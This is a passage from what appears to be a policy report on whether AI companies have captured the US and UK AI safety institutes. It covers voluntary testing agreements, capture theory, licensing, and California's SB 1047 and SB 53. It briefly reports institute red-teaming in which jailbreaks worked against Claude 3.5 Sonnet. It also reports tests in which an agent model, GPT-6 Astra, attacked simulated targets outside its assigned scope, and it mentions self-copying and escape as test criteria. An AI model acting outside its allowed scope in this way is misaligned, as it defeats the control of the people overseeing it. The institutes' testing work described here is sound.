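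The strongest link between the companies' submissions and the institute's new mission is that in March OpenAI suggested remaking the institute into a single point of entry for companies, and in June the Commerce Department described it as industry's primary point of contact. Lutnick's officials may have taken the idea from OpenAI. They may also have thought of it themselves, since the department's main job is to promote American business and most companies that deal with several federal agencies would prefer a single contact. The rest of the new mission looks less like what companies had asked for. None of the three submissions asked the government to drop civil society from the institute's work, and the old institute had never had the power to burden a company.

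The administration had its own reasons for the 2025 changes. In Paris in February 2025, four months before Lutnick's announcement, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and promised American dominance in AI. Cruz's amendment against equitable design shows that Republicans in Congress were hostile to work on bias well before that. Anyone who knew these views but nothing about the companies could have predicted most of the changes.

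The companies' conduct in 2024 also counts against the idea that they wanted a narrower institute. While Biden was President, they asked Congress to set its purposes in law, which would have made Lutnick's rewrite harder, though not impossible. The House bill listed evaluations among the activities the centre "may include", so a new director could have dropped some of them. But a company planning to have the institute weakened after the election would have had no reason to help protect it first.

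The change of administration therefore explains the new mission better than corporate lobbying does, but it does not explain why the mission's critics found so little support. The coalition of 2024 had united around standards, testing and American leadership. The administration kept all three and cut what the companies had never defended. An agency that depends on a coalition for its survival can lose whatever the coalition does not value, even if nobody asks for the cut. The TVA's farm programme similarly left out tenants and Black farmers whom its powerful allies did not care about. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, because nobody in the industry acted to bring it about, but the people left out lose as much as they would under capture.

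Letters, emails or meeting notes written between March and June 2025 could show whether OpenAI or any other developer helped draft the new mission. The incoming Congress may look for them. Lau and colleagues list the White House's ties to industry among the subjects Democrats have promised to investigate.

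## Testing agreements between companies and the institutes

Several of the companies that lobbied for the US institute also made agreements with it that let government staff examine unreleased products, where they may find something that embarrasses the company.

### What each side gives

The US institute made its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, which is usually not legally binding (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The companies would provide major new models before and after public release, and the two sides would do joint research on measuring and reducing risks (ANSI, *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024)). In return, MeriTalk reported, the institute would suggest safety improvements. Free testing by experts is a good reason for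 a company to sign, and Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said the testing would help the company find and reduce risks (quoted in Alder, *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*).

The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024. It shared the results with the American institute under a partnership the two had signed in April. When a company shares a model with one institute, both may therefore see the test results.

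The May 2026 agreements added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the evaluations would take place before and after models' release, some in classified settings. Testers from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the institute convenes. NIST had also renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* described the changes as reflecting the Trump administration's priorities.

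NIST did not state in its 2026 announcement who can end an agreement, what the institute may publish, or what happens after a bad result. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company that wants to leave hardly needs a termination clause. It can stop offering new models, or offer them too late for testers to find much. The government can evidently reopen the terms too, as it did with the 2024 agreements.

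NIST presents the agreements as a way to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to fix a fault that testing finds and whether to release the model anyway. In one case, companies did make changes. After the US institute was renamed, NIST reported that its staff and the British institute's had found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies had published posts describing their improvements. The products became safer, but the public learned about the faults largely from the companies themselves.

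The British institute's arrangements are no stricter, since it also depends on the companies' goodwill. A developer that ignored a warning from either institute would risk bad publicity and perhaps a new law, which may be enough to make most developers listen. But the risk of publicity exists only if someone outside the company and the government hears about the warning.

### When the firm knows more than the regulator

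An office that depends on firms for information will tend to make decisions those firms like, even if everyone involved is honest. The political scientist Nolan McCarty developed this argument after the financial crisis. *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty 2013) recounts that some reformers wanted to break up large banks, while their opponents thought government restructuring would do harm. The middle position, which largely won, left the basic structure of finance alone and gave regulators more capacity and power to watch it. How well that works depends on how well the regulators understand what they are watching. In *New working paper* (2011), McCarty summarises his argument by saying that policy tends to favour the regulated industry where policymaking is complex.

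He developed the idea in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), a mathematical model in which a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows much more than anyone else about what different policies would do, and it puts some effort into regulating itself. The agency can learn only by monitoring that effort. As the subject becomes more complex, the resulting policy moves closer to what the firm wants. The agency then has little to gain by overruling the firm, because it would be replacing a policy the firm understands with one whose effects nobody knows.

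In the model, a hostile agency may also do worse than a friendly one, because a firm that expects the agency to use what it learns to impose unwelcome rules will invest less in regulating itself. The firm also profits from knowing more than the agency, gains that McCarty calls "expertise rents". Wallach explains that a legislature concerned about such effects may prefer an agency sympathetic to the firm, which would look like capture to an outsider.

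An example with invented figures, much simpler than McCarty's mathematics, shows why the public might accept this. Suppose an industry produces benefits of 100 and, without regulation, harm of 130.

| Policy | Benefits | Harm that remains | Net benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100 | 130 | −30 |
| A ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A regulator that depends on the firm and has its trust | 100 | 40 | 60 |
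| A regulator that depends on the firm and lacks its trust | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| A regulator with complete knowledge of its own | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The trusted regulator tolerates 30 more harm than a fully informed one would, and the firm saves the cost of preventing it. That gap alone doesn't show capture, because the regulator may be doing the best it can with what it knows. The public is also 60 better off than under a ban and 90 better off than with no regulation. If the firm had hidden information from the regulator, the same gap would be evidence of capture, because the firm would have acted to create it. Moss and Carpenter conclude that an industry's advantage in a complex field doesn't show capture, and that researchers have to examine how the industry influenced the decision.

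Wallach doubts two assumptions that he thinks drive McCarty's results. One is that an agency could learn a policy's true effects if it spent enough money. The other is that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. If a firm doesn't understand these costs either, its preferred policy may be bad for everyone, and deferring to it is harder to defend.

In Laurence Tai's model in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, an industry can spend money in ways that change how an official thinks. Some of this spending only influences the official, while some also produces information that improves policy. The chance to win the official over can lead the industry to supply more information, so an official who can't be influenced at all may end up knowing less. An AI company's decision to give testers early access is the kind of spending that also produces useful information, unlike a dinner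 for the institute's director.

### A tester that sees models by consent

The AI institutes depend on companies in a different way than McCarty's agency does. His agency learns by watching the firm, but an institute's staff can run a model themselves, with its safeguards removed, and can draw on classified knowledge that the developer lacks. The British institute has also found vulnerabilities that developers missed, which supports Wallach's doubt that firms fully understand their own products. In this respect the institutes have less reason to defer to the companies than a bank regulator has to defer to banks.

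The institutes are weaker in another respect, because they can't require companies to show them their models. Moss and Carpenter mention American drug regulation as a complex field where the benefits of regulation have overcome the information problem. The FDA also gets most of its evidence from manufacturers, but it doesn't approve a drug if the manufacturer withholds that evidence. An AI developer can still sell a model that it withholds from an institute.

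McCarty's result about hostile agencies may help explain why the companies share so much. A developer risks little by handing over a model without safeguards if the testers have no power to use their findings against the developer. The 2024 House bill, which would have barred regulators from using information the companies gave the institute, relied on the same reasoning. Generous access is therefore to be expected from a self-interested company dealing with a weak body, whether or not that body is captured.

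Giving an institute power over releases could therefore reduce what companies tell it. A law could make them hand over finished models, but it would be harder to make them search their own models for dangers as energetically if each discovery might delay a product. This is a drawback of compulsory testing, although McCarty's model does not estimate how large it would be for AI, and the companies have other reasons to search, such as avoiding lawsuits.

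Voluntary testing is more usefully compared with testing by a better-funded institute that has a legal right of access than with no testing or a ban on new models. It is much better than no testing and has much smaller drawbacks than a ban, but critics of the institutes don't have to choose among these. Moss and Carpenter warn against assuming that complexity leaves only extreme options. The companies' support for the present arrangement doesn't show that the public would be worse off with a better-funded institute that had a legal right of access.

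### Staff, methods and money

Even an institute that runs its own tests may come to see risk the way the companies do. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) bases his account of cultural capture partly on experiments about loyalty and status, which he applies to regulators and the firms they oversee. In one experiment, members of a Swiss officer training programme trusted people in their own randomly assigned platoon more than people in other platoons. In another, participants offered more money to players whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz.

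Movement between government and industry jobs strengthens these ties. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. He also describes a visit by staff of the new consumer finance bureau to a large financial company, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took to be one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the company's banking regulator.

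People have moved in both directions between AI companies and the institutes. Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI, became the US institute's head of AI safety in 2024. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind to help lead its research. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025. No one seems to have counted such moves for the AI institutes, as Kwak did for finance. Because the institutes are small, the moves of a few senior people probably matter more than the total.

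Experience at a company doesn't necessarily make an official sympathetic to it. Christiano had left OpenAI years earlier and was well known for his worries about dangerous AI. Kwak contrasts financial regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people who already want to protect the environment. People who join an AI institute because they fear what the technology could do may be stricter with the companies than a career official. But some developers recruit from the same circle, so a government tester might regard a company's safety researchers as colleagues and trust their account of a problem more than an outside critic's.

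The companies also help decide how governments test AI. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the US institute's consortium in February 2024 to help develop guidelines on testing and managing risk, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Developers know a lot about how models fail, so excluding them would make the guidelines worse. But with their involvement, the tests may cover the failures that developers already look for and miss others.

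Outside academics could correct this, and Kwak recommends giving them a larger role in regulation generally. But academics can depend on industry too. Wallach summarises a chapter in which the economist Luigi Zingales argues that business has captured much of economics, because economists want corporate positions and need data that only companies have. Researchers who study frontier models similarly need access to the models and may later want a job with a developer. A panel of professors would be a weaker check if most of them relied on the companies they were judging.

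The institutes and companies also have some financial ties. In July 2025, the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its backers. The fund supports outside researchers and does not pay for the institute's tests of Anthropic's models. Still, the institute would have another reason to avoid a quarrel with a backer. Anthropic's public call in 2023 for another $15 million for NIST is less of a problem, because Congress would have provided that money and Anthropic could not have withdrawn it.

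The British government is also a potential customer. In February 2025, when it renamed the institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Ministers who are promoting a company's product could be reluctant to publish a report about its dangers, even if the company asks them for nothing.

Kwak thinks that in most cases nobody can prove cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. His opening example is a lawsuit over credit card late fees. While a customer was suing Citibank, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that supported the bank's case, and the Supreme Court deferred to it, although twenty-five states had backed the customer. Kwak concedes that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee limits might have made credit cheaper, and that the regulator may simply have thought it was reading the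 law correctly. Nobody has linked any of the moves or payments described above to a particular test result at an AI institute.

### Findings the companies would not have wanted

The institutes have published results that made the companies look bad. In November 2024, they reported on their joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and most of them worked. Anthropic kept cooperating, and the following year both institutes found security problems in its systems. This is some evidence that the company's support did not depend on favourable results, although a company expecting stricter laws might tolerate a good deal of criticism to preserve a voluntary scheme.

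The British institute's reports of August and September 2026 were more serious, describing AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) acting outside the scope their testers had set. The Next Web reported that in the September tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked simulated targets outside its task, and had done so much more often than an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI was promoting Astra as its flagship at the time. A captured institute would have had good reason to withhold this finding or leave the model unnamed.

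Two features of the September report slightly weaken it as evidence of independence. The testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks, so the company could say that its customers would not see the same behaviour. The report also came out more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, too late to influence the first customers' decisions. Testers need time to write up their work, and they may not have wanted to disclose details of an unreleased product. There is no evidence that OpenAI asked for a delay.

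The institutes have sometimes protected companies from embarrassment. In May 2024, the British institute published test results for five models but identified them only by colours. All five were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and readers could not tell which company had the worst record. The institute was then seven months old and had no legal right to access companies' models, so it may have had to offer anonymity to get them. It has since become more willing to name the models it criticises, as the Astra report shows.

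The American institute has become less open, and in August 2026 members of Congress questioned its decision to stop publishing certain safety reports. In 2025, it had published a highly critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Criticising foreign models by name while saying little about American ones would suit American developers. But the institute's official mission has included comparing American AI with foreign systems since June 2025, so the administration's policy could explain the difference without any pressure from the companies.

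Research on mine safety gives a reason to take that explanation seriously. Critics had blamed periods of weak enforcement on the industry's hold over federal mine inspectors. Moss and Carpenter describe a study by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, which found that political appointees measurably affected the inspectors' actions, beyond the industry's influence. The inspectors were also more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. If the US institute follows the same pattern, it will say more about American models after a serious accident or a change of president, even if the companies' views stay the same.

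There is no documented case of an institute withholding, delaying or softening a result because a company asked it to. This is limited reassurance, because the institutes do most of their work in private, and both the company and the testers would have reasons to keep such a request secret. The best evidence would be a comparison of a draft report with the published version, or an account from a former tester. The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press described reporting to a White House office, but neither is known to have described interference by a company.

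### Which safeguards the institutes have

The two institutes have some of the safeguards that Carpenter and Moss's book recommends, to different degrees.

| Safeguard | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment and court review | Little use, because it makes no binding rules | Little use, for the same reason |
| Press and legislative scrutiny | Press reports and questions from Congress | Press reports and an inquiry by MPs |
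| Expertise of its own | Limited by a budget of $10 million a year | Stronger, with about eight times the money |
| Views from outside industry | Universities and civil society groups in its consortium | Outside researchers funded through its grants |
| Involvement of other public bodies | Testers from other agencies, and results shared with the UK | Results shared with the US |
| A formal check on failures to act | None evident | None evident |

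Expertise is probably the most important of these. Moss and Carpenter describe Cuéllar's comparison of three public health agencies with the federal bureau that oversees gun dealers. The health agencies had built up their own scientific knowledge, which gave them more standing and more independence from industry. The British institute has gone further in building its own expertise, but neither institute can match developers' pay, and a young researcher could reasonably see a few years there as good preparation for a company job.

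Having two institutes is an unintended safeguard, because a company that wanted to bury a result would have to persuade both governments. Moss and Carpenter's worry that dividing oversight could spread scarce experts too thinly applies less when the regulators belong to different countries, because each government pays for its own staff. In September 2026, the British institute published its findings on Astra while its American counterpart was being criticised for saying too little.

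This protection depends on both institutes testing the same models. A developer unhappy with the British reports could share its next model only with the Americans, and neither country's law would prevent it. Publishing the agreements' terms would make such a choice easier to notice. A fixed timetable for releasing results would also help, since outsiders currently cannot tell whether a report is delayed or will never appear.

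## Licensing proposals, California's bills and the charge that safety rules protect incumbents

In 2023 the head of OpenAI asked Congress to require a licence to build or release powerful models. Such a requirement would keep competitors out of the market far better than a voluntary testing institute can, and his request prompted much of the later suspicion that AI safety policy is a business strategy.

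### Altman's request for a licence

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were in charge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (Hendrix, 2023, rush transcript in *Transcript*). He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.

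Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was for systems much more powerful than those of 2023. He suggested to Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to decide who needed one was by the amount of computing used to train a model, though he preferred a test of capability, such as whether a model could help create new biological agents. He proposed lighter rules for small companies, researchers and open-source projects, and warned Senator Peter Welch against a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't".

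After Altman answered Welch, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI companies, warned of regulatory capture. He said a new regime might only look like action, or might impose so many duties on firms that "only the big players can do it". Marcus supported regulation and had just asked for a safety review before any wide release, modelled on the FDA's.

Another of Altman's answers better supports his critics. Senator Cory Booker asked whether he worried about a few companies dominating AI. Altman saw both benefits and dangers, and the benefit he named was that the government would have fewer companies to watch closely at the leading edge. A cartel might make the same argument, though Altman added that consumers needed a choice of providers.

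The industry did not agree on licensing. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a much older and larger company than OpenAI, told the senators she didn't think they should create a new agency and urged them to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. OpenAI did not support licensing for long. Fortune (2025) contrasted the 2023 hearing with Altman's return to the Senate in May 2025, when he asked for regulation that "does not slow us down".

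If OpenAI had wanted licensing mainly to keep out competitors, it would have had more reason to want it in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap and capable open-weight models. OpenAI's change of position is therefore evidence against that motive, but only weak evidence, because the Trump administration would have refused a licensing scheme anyway.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

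The economist Bruce Yandle had described forty years earlier how a sincere campaign can serve a hidden commercial interest. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled joining a White House economic council in 1976 and expecting to teach regulators some economics, which many of them already knew. He was more surprised that industries did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would remove them.

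His explanation is named after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted them because they had no legal competitors on Sundays. The two groups did not have to cooperate. Regulators were also content with the laws because they could easily check whether a bar was closed.

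Yandle expanded the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). The Baptists give politicians a public reason to act, the bootleggers supply money and lobbying, and neither is enough alone. The Baptists also help to police the law afterwards, so the bootleggers don't have to. Yandle thought the details of a rule showed who stood to gain. Bootleggers would support a ban on Sunday sales but never a ban on Sunday drinking, because they would lose their customers.

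His best example is the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke. Plants had to install them even if they burned coal with little sulphur in it. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because western low-sulphur coal lost its main advantage. Yandle listed other clues to look for:

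- stricter limits for new plants than for existing ones
- exemptions for whoever is already in business
- rules that demand a particular technology instead of a result

Like Stigler's theory, Yandle's can't prove who caused a rule. He also cited the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which made $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, up 81% from a year earlier, after courts and officials closed millions of acres of federal forest to protect the northern spotted owl. The company plainly gained, but his account does not show that it caused the closures. The theory also does not show that the Baptists are wrong, since owls may be worth protecting even if a timber company profits.

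### Andreessen's version

Three weeks after Altman's testimony, the investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He applied Yandle's idea of bootleggers and Baptists to AI, using national Prohibition in the 1920s as his example instead of Sunday closing laws. SiliconANGLE (2023) summarised his Baptists as people who spread a moral panic about the technology and his bootleggers as those who take advantage of it. Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win and get "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel". In a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) reported, he said big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" in which nobody could enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers".

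This became the standard charge of the accelerationists, who want AI developed fast and think most safety rules do harm. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen described successful startups that enter politics to "pull the rope ladder up behind them". His firm's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, wrote in 2024 that the largest technology companies had used Senate forums on AI in autumn 2023 to push for licences that would shut out most competitors.

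The charge relies on a plausible commercial motive. AI companies spend enormous sums on models that customers can replace fairly easily. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026, a columnist at PJ Media pointed out that the law firm Latham & Watkins was building its own system from open-weight models, which would deprive AI companies of the firm's fees and data. The columnist argued that Anthropic needed a moat, or lasting protection from competitors, and that governments usually provide one. The column is openly partisan, but Stigler's theory predicts the same motive, as it does for butter producers facing competition from margarine.

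Andreessen's main historical evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to prevent another banking crisis. He argued that the big banks took control of it, because the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 are now much larger. Their growth doesn't show that they obtained the law or grew because of it. The number of new banks is a better test of his theory, and it did collapse in the United States after 2009. But *Where Are All the New Banks?*, by the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, estimates that low interest rates and weak demand would have caused at least 75% of the collapse without any change in regulation. Rules may explain part of the remainder, so Andreessen's example supports a much weaker claim than the one he made.

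In the last weeks of the Biden administration, he also said that officials had told him AI would be a business of two or three large companies under close government control, and that he should not fund AI startups. He said he was partly paraphrasing, and this report has only his account of the meetings. If it is accurate, it shows that some officials wanted a protected oligopoly, but not that the companies had asked them for one.

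In his essay, Andreessen also advises readers to discount warnings from people who earn a living from AI safety. The same discount applies to him, because his firm owns stakes in AI startups, including the French open-weight developer Mistral, and would gain from light regulation just as OpenAI might gain from a licence. His argument still has to be judged on its merits, and it has two parts, one about cost and one about open models.

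### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

A company needs roughly the same safety report, lawyers and auditor for one powerful model whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The table shows how a hypothetical compliance cost of $2 million a year would burden firms of different sizes, with and without an exemption for those below $500 million in revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost if the law exempts smaller firms |
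|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% of revenue | Nothing |
| $50 million | 4% | Nothing |
| Just over $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the accelerationists are right. The burden on the smallest firm is 4,000 times the burden on the largest, and a firm that must spend 40% of its revenue on compliance will probably not survive. a16z has asked policymakers to count such costs to startups before adopting a rule, which is reasonable even if one rejects the rest of the argument.

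With an exemption, the heaviest burden on any firm is the cost divided by the threshold, or 0.4% here. A firm at the threshold would pay 4% if the cost reached $20 million a year. The $2 million is only an assumption, and analyses by California's legislative committees can't replace it because they estimate what a bill will cost the state's budget, not what companies will spend.

Revenue can also be a misleading measure of what an AI startup can afford. A company with $5 million in sales might spend $100 million of its investors' money training one model. A report that costs $2 million would equal 40% of its sales but only 2% of its training bill, so a company that can afford to train such a model can usually afford the report.

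Exempting small companies does much less to answer the fear of a licence. Under Altman's plan, a small company would be free of the strictest rules until its models approached the capability of OpenAI's. It would then need an official's approval just as it was becoming a serious competitor. If it had raised $1 billion from investors who expected a return of 20% a year, a six-month wait would cost them about $100 million in expected returns, while OpenAI went on selling the models it already had a licence for. As with Carpenter's drug makers, the delay would do more harm than the paperwork, and this could happen even if the officials were honest.

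### Why rules on release fall hardest on open models

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can monitor its use, block a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this once other people have copied them. If a law requires developers to monitor misuse, be able to shut a model down, or take responsibility for altered versions, a closed developer can comply at some expense, but an open one may be unable to.

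Open models matter for competition because many small firms use them to enter the market. a16z argues that open-source software lowers barriers to entry and lets researchers check and build on one another's work. If the law discourages companies from publishing models, startups lose that route into the market even if the law exempts them.

In November 2025, Yann LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open-source competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist, reportedly about to leave, and had long argued for open models. Anthropic had published a report on a large cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy had responded by calling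 for tougher regulation. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had made a similar accusation.

The incident doesn't fit LeCun's theory well, because the attackers used Anthropic's own closed model. A company inventing a scare about open models would more likely choose an attack that used one. Anthropic could still gain if lawmakers concluded that all powerful models need strict controls, since it already has such controls and publishers of open weights can't impose them.

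The harder problem for the accelerationists is that nobody can recall an open model once it is released. This makes such rules burdensome, but it also makes open models riskier, since one might turn out to help people build a biological weapon. A legislature that cared only about safety might therefore write the same rule as one that wanted to protect Anthropic. The accelerationists' best reply is that rules should target people who misuse AI, whichever model they use. That works for ordinary crimes, but prosecution is a poor remedy for a weapon that kills thousands of people.

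### SB 1047

California gave both parts of the argument their first serious test with SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and the legislature passed that August. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut down the models they controlled, hire an outside auditor each year and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue developers, but it didn't create a licence.

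a16z later described the bill as "banning open source", demanding audits that were almost impossible to pass and, in some versions, hitting hobbyists and individual coders as hard as the giants. The last point has some basis. The original text also covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ calculations, so it would have reached cheaper models as methods improved. The sponsors removed that clause and added the $100 million test, which no hobbyist could meet.

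One clause would have made publishing open models riskier, though none banned them. Responsibility for an altered model would have passed from its developer to the person who altered it only if that person had spent more than $10 million and used a large amount of computing. If Meta published a model and someone spent $9 million adapting it, Meta would still have had to take reasonable care that the new version didn't cause a catastrophe. Meta objected that this would deter companies from releasing open models. Of the bill's provisions, this one best fits the accelerationists' charge, although it also had an obvious safety purpose.

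The companies accused of using safety rules to protect their position mostly opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set any such rules. Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm and the startup investor Y Combinator also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. One change removed a provision that would have let the attorney general sue a developer over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

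SB 1047 protected small firms by covering only the largest and most expensive models. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected to this limit because smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and he said the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

### SB 53 and New York's law

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed a lighter bill by Wiener, SB 53. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but reserves its main duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish basic information about new models, report serious safety incidents to the state and not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The law has no annual audit, no shutdown requirement and no liability for versions of a model that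 other people have altered. A company can release open weights under the law if it publishes the required documents.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, but OpenAI did not. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had joined the European Union's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. In practice, that agency would have been the institute at NIST, with which OpenAI already had an agreement. The request resembled the bargain OpenAI had offered the White House in March, and it is the most direct attempt on record to substitute a voluntary agreement with an institute for a binding law. California accepted only a narrow version. Under SB 53, state officials may let companies follow a federal standard for reporting incidents if it is at least as strict as the state's.

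More companies praised the law after it was signed. A letter from more than 70 House members, published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), quotes OpenAI as welcoming a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" and Meta as calling the law "a positive step". The members were arguing against a federal ban on state AI laws, and they presented these remarks as agreement that California was going in the right direction. Polite statements about a law that has already passed are weak evidence of support for it. Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen's firm, acknowledged that SB 53 had thoughtful provisions for startups but still thought it risked squeezing them out because it regulated how companies develop the technology.

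New York followed with the RAISE Act, which a16z had criticised as another barrier for developers. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

### How the companies' positions fit the charge

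Entry-barrier capture and corrosive capture predict different behaviour. Large developers seeking to keep out competitors would have supported SB 1047, the strictest bill on offer, while those seeking weaker regulation would have supported the voluntary federal institute and resisted binding laws.

| | Letter to Congress for a permanent federal institute, October 2024 | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
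|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Opposed | Asked for federal agreements to count instead, then welcomed the result |
| Google | Signed | Opposed | Did not endorse it |
| Meta | Signed | Opposed | Called it a positive step after it passed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Said benefits probably outweighed costs, after changes | Endorsed |
| Andreessen's firm | Did not sign | Opposed | Critical |

OpenAI, Google and Meta all backed the institute within weeks of opposing the strongest state bill. This is the pattern of corrosive capture, not the one Andreessen described, and it concerns the institutes more directly than Altman's remarks about licences. It doesn't prove capture, because a company could sincerely prefer federal testers to fifty sets of state rules. OpenAI's request to Newsom is harder to explain by such a preference, because the federal agreement it wanted California to accept was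 not a standard.

In their other lobbying, large firms have mostly opposed rules as well. Eight days after Altman proposed licensing to senators, he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, a remark he soon withdrew. In 2025 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to the Financial Times, and Andreessen's firm wanted one too. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm became leading donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. Andreessen's theory has trouble explaining why his firm, which champions startups, and the president of a supposed cartel member funded the same campaign.

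Accelerationists can reply that a law with a threshold comes to cover more companies over time. A law that covers five companies today gives officials forms, staff and a habit of oversight, and a later legislature can extend it to fifty. Even if legislators never change a threshold set as a number of calculations, many more firms will cross it as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million now will cost $25 million in four years. Yandle would add that regulators like a simple count of calculations because it spares them difficult judgements, so they may keep using it after it no longer identifies the dangerous models.

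The bills had some protection against a lowered threshold. SB 1047 would have let officials change the computing threshold but not the $100 million test. Under SB 53, a state department recommends updates to the law's definitions each year, and the legislature has to pass any change. Legislatures also raise thresholds. Dodd-Frank applied its stricter supervision to banks with more than $50 billion in assets, and Congress raised that figure to $250 billion in 2018 after years of complaints from medium-sized banks. The fear of a lower threshold is reasonable, and it is a reason to write the exemption firmly into the law, but it is weak evidence of why a company supported the law.

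Anthropic is the best remaining candidate for a bootlegger, since it supported SB 53, a binding law that most of its rivals resisted. The law gave Anthropic little protection from newcomers, because its main duties don't apply to small firms but do apply in full to Anthropic, which has far more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic may have gained an advantage over other large developers, since it already published a safety framework of the kind the law requires and so spent less on complying than a rival that had to start from nothing. But that commercial advantage is small for companies with billions in revenue, and Anthropic would have gained it even if it had endorsed the law out of conviction.

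## How the capture charge against Anthropic became a political cost

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Investors had been making this charge against AI companies since 2023. Sacks was also a venture capitalist, but he belonged to the administration that set the US institute's mission and chose its director. If the charge led officials to distrust whatever Anthropic supported, Anthropic's support could hurt the institute.

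### Clark's essay and the replies

Sacks was responding to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay Jack Clark published in his newsletter in October 2025. Clark recalled that as a child, he feared the shapes in his dark bedroom until he turned on the light and saw a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he wrote, people turn on the light and find a real creature that its makers don't fully understand. He wanted developers to admit their own fears and listen to the public's.

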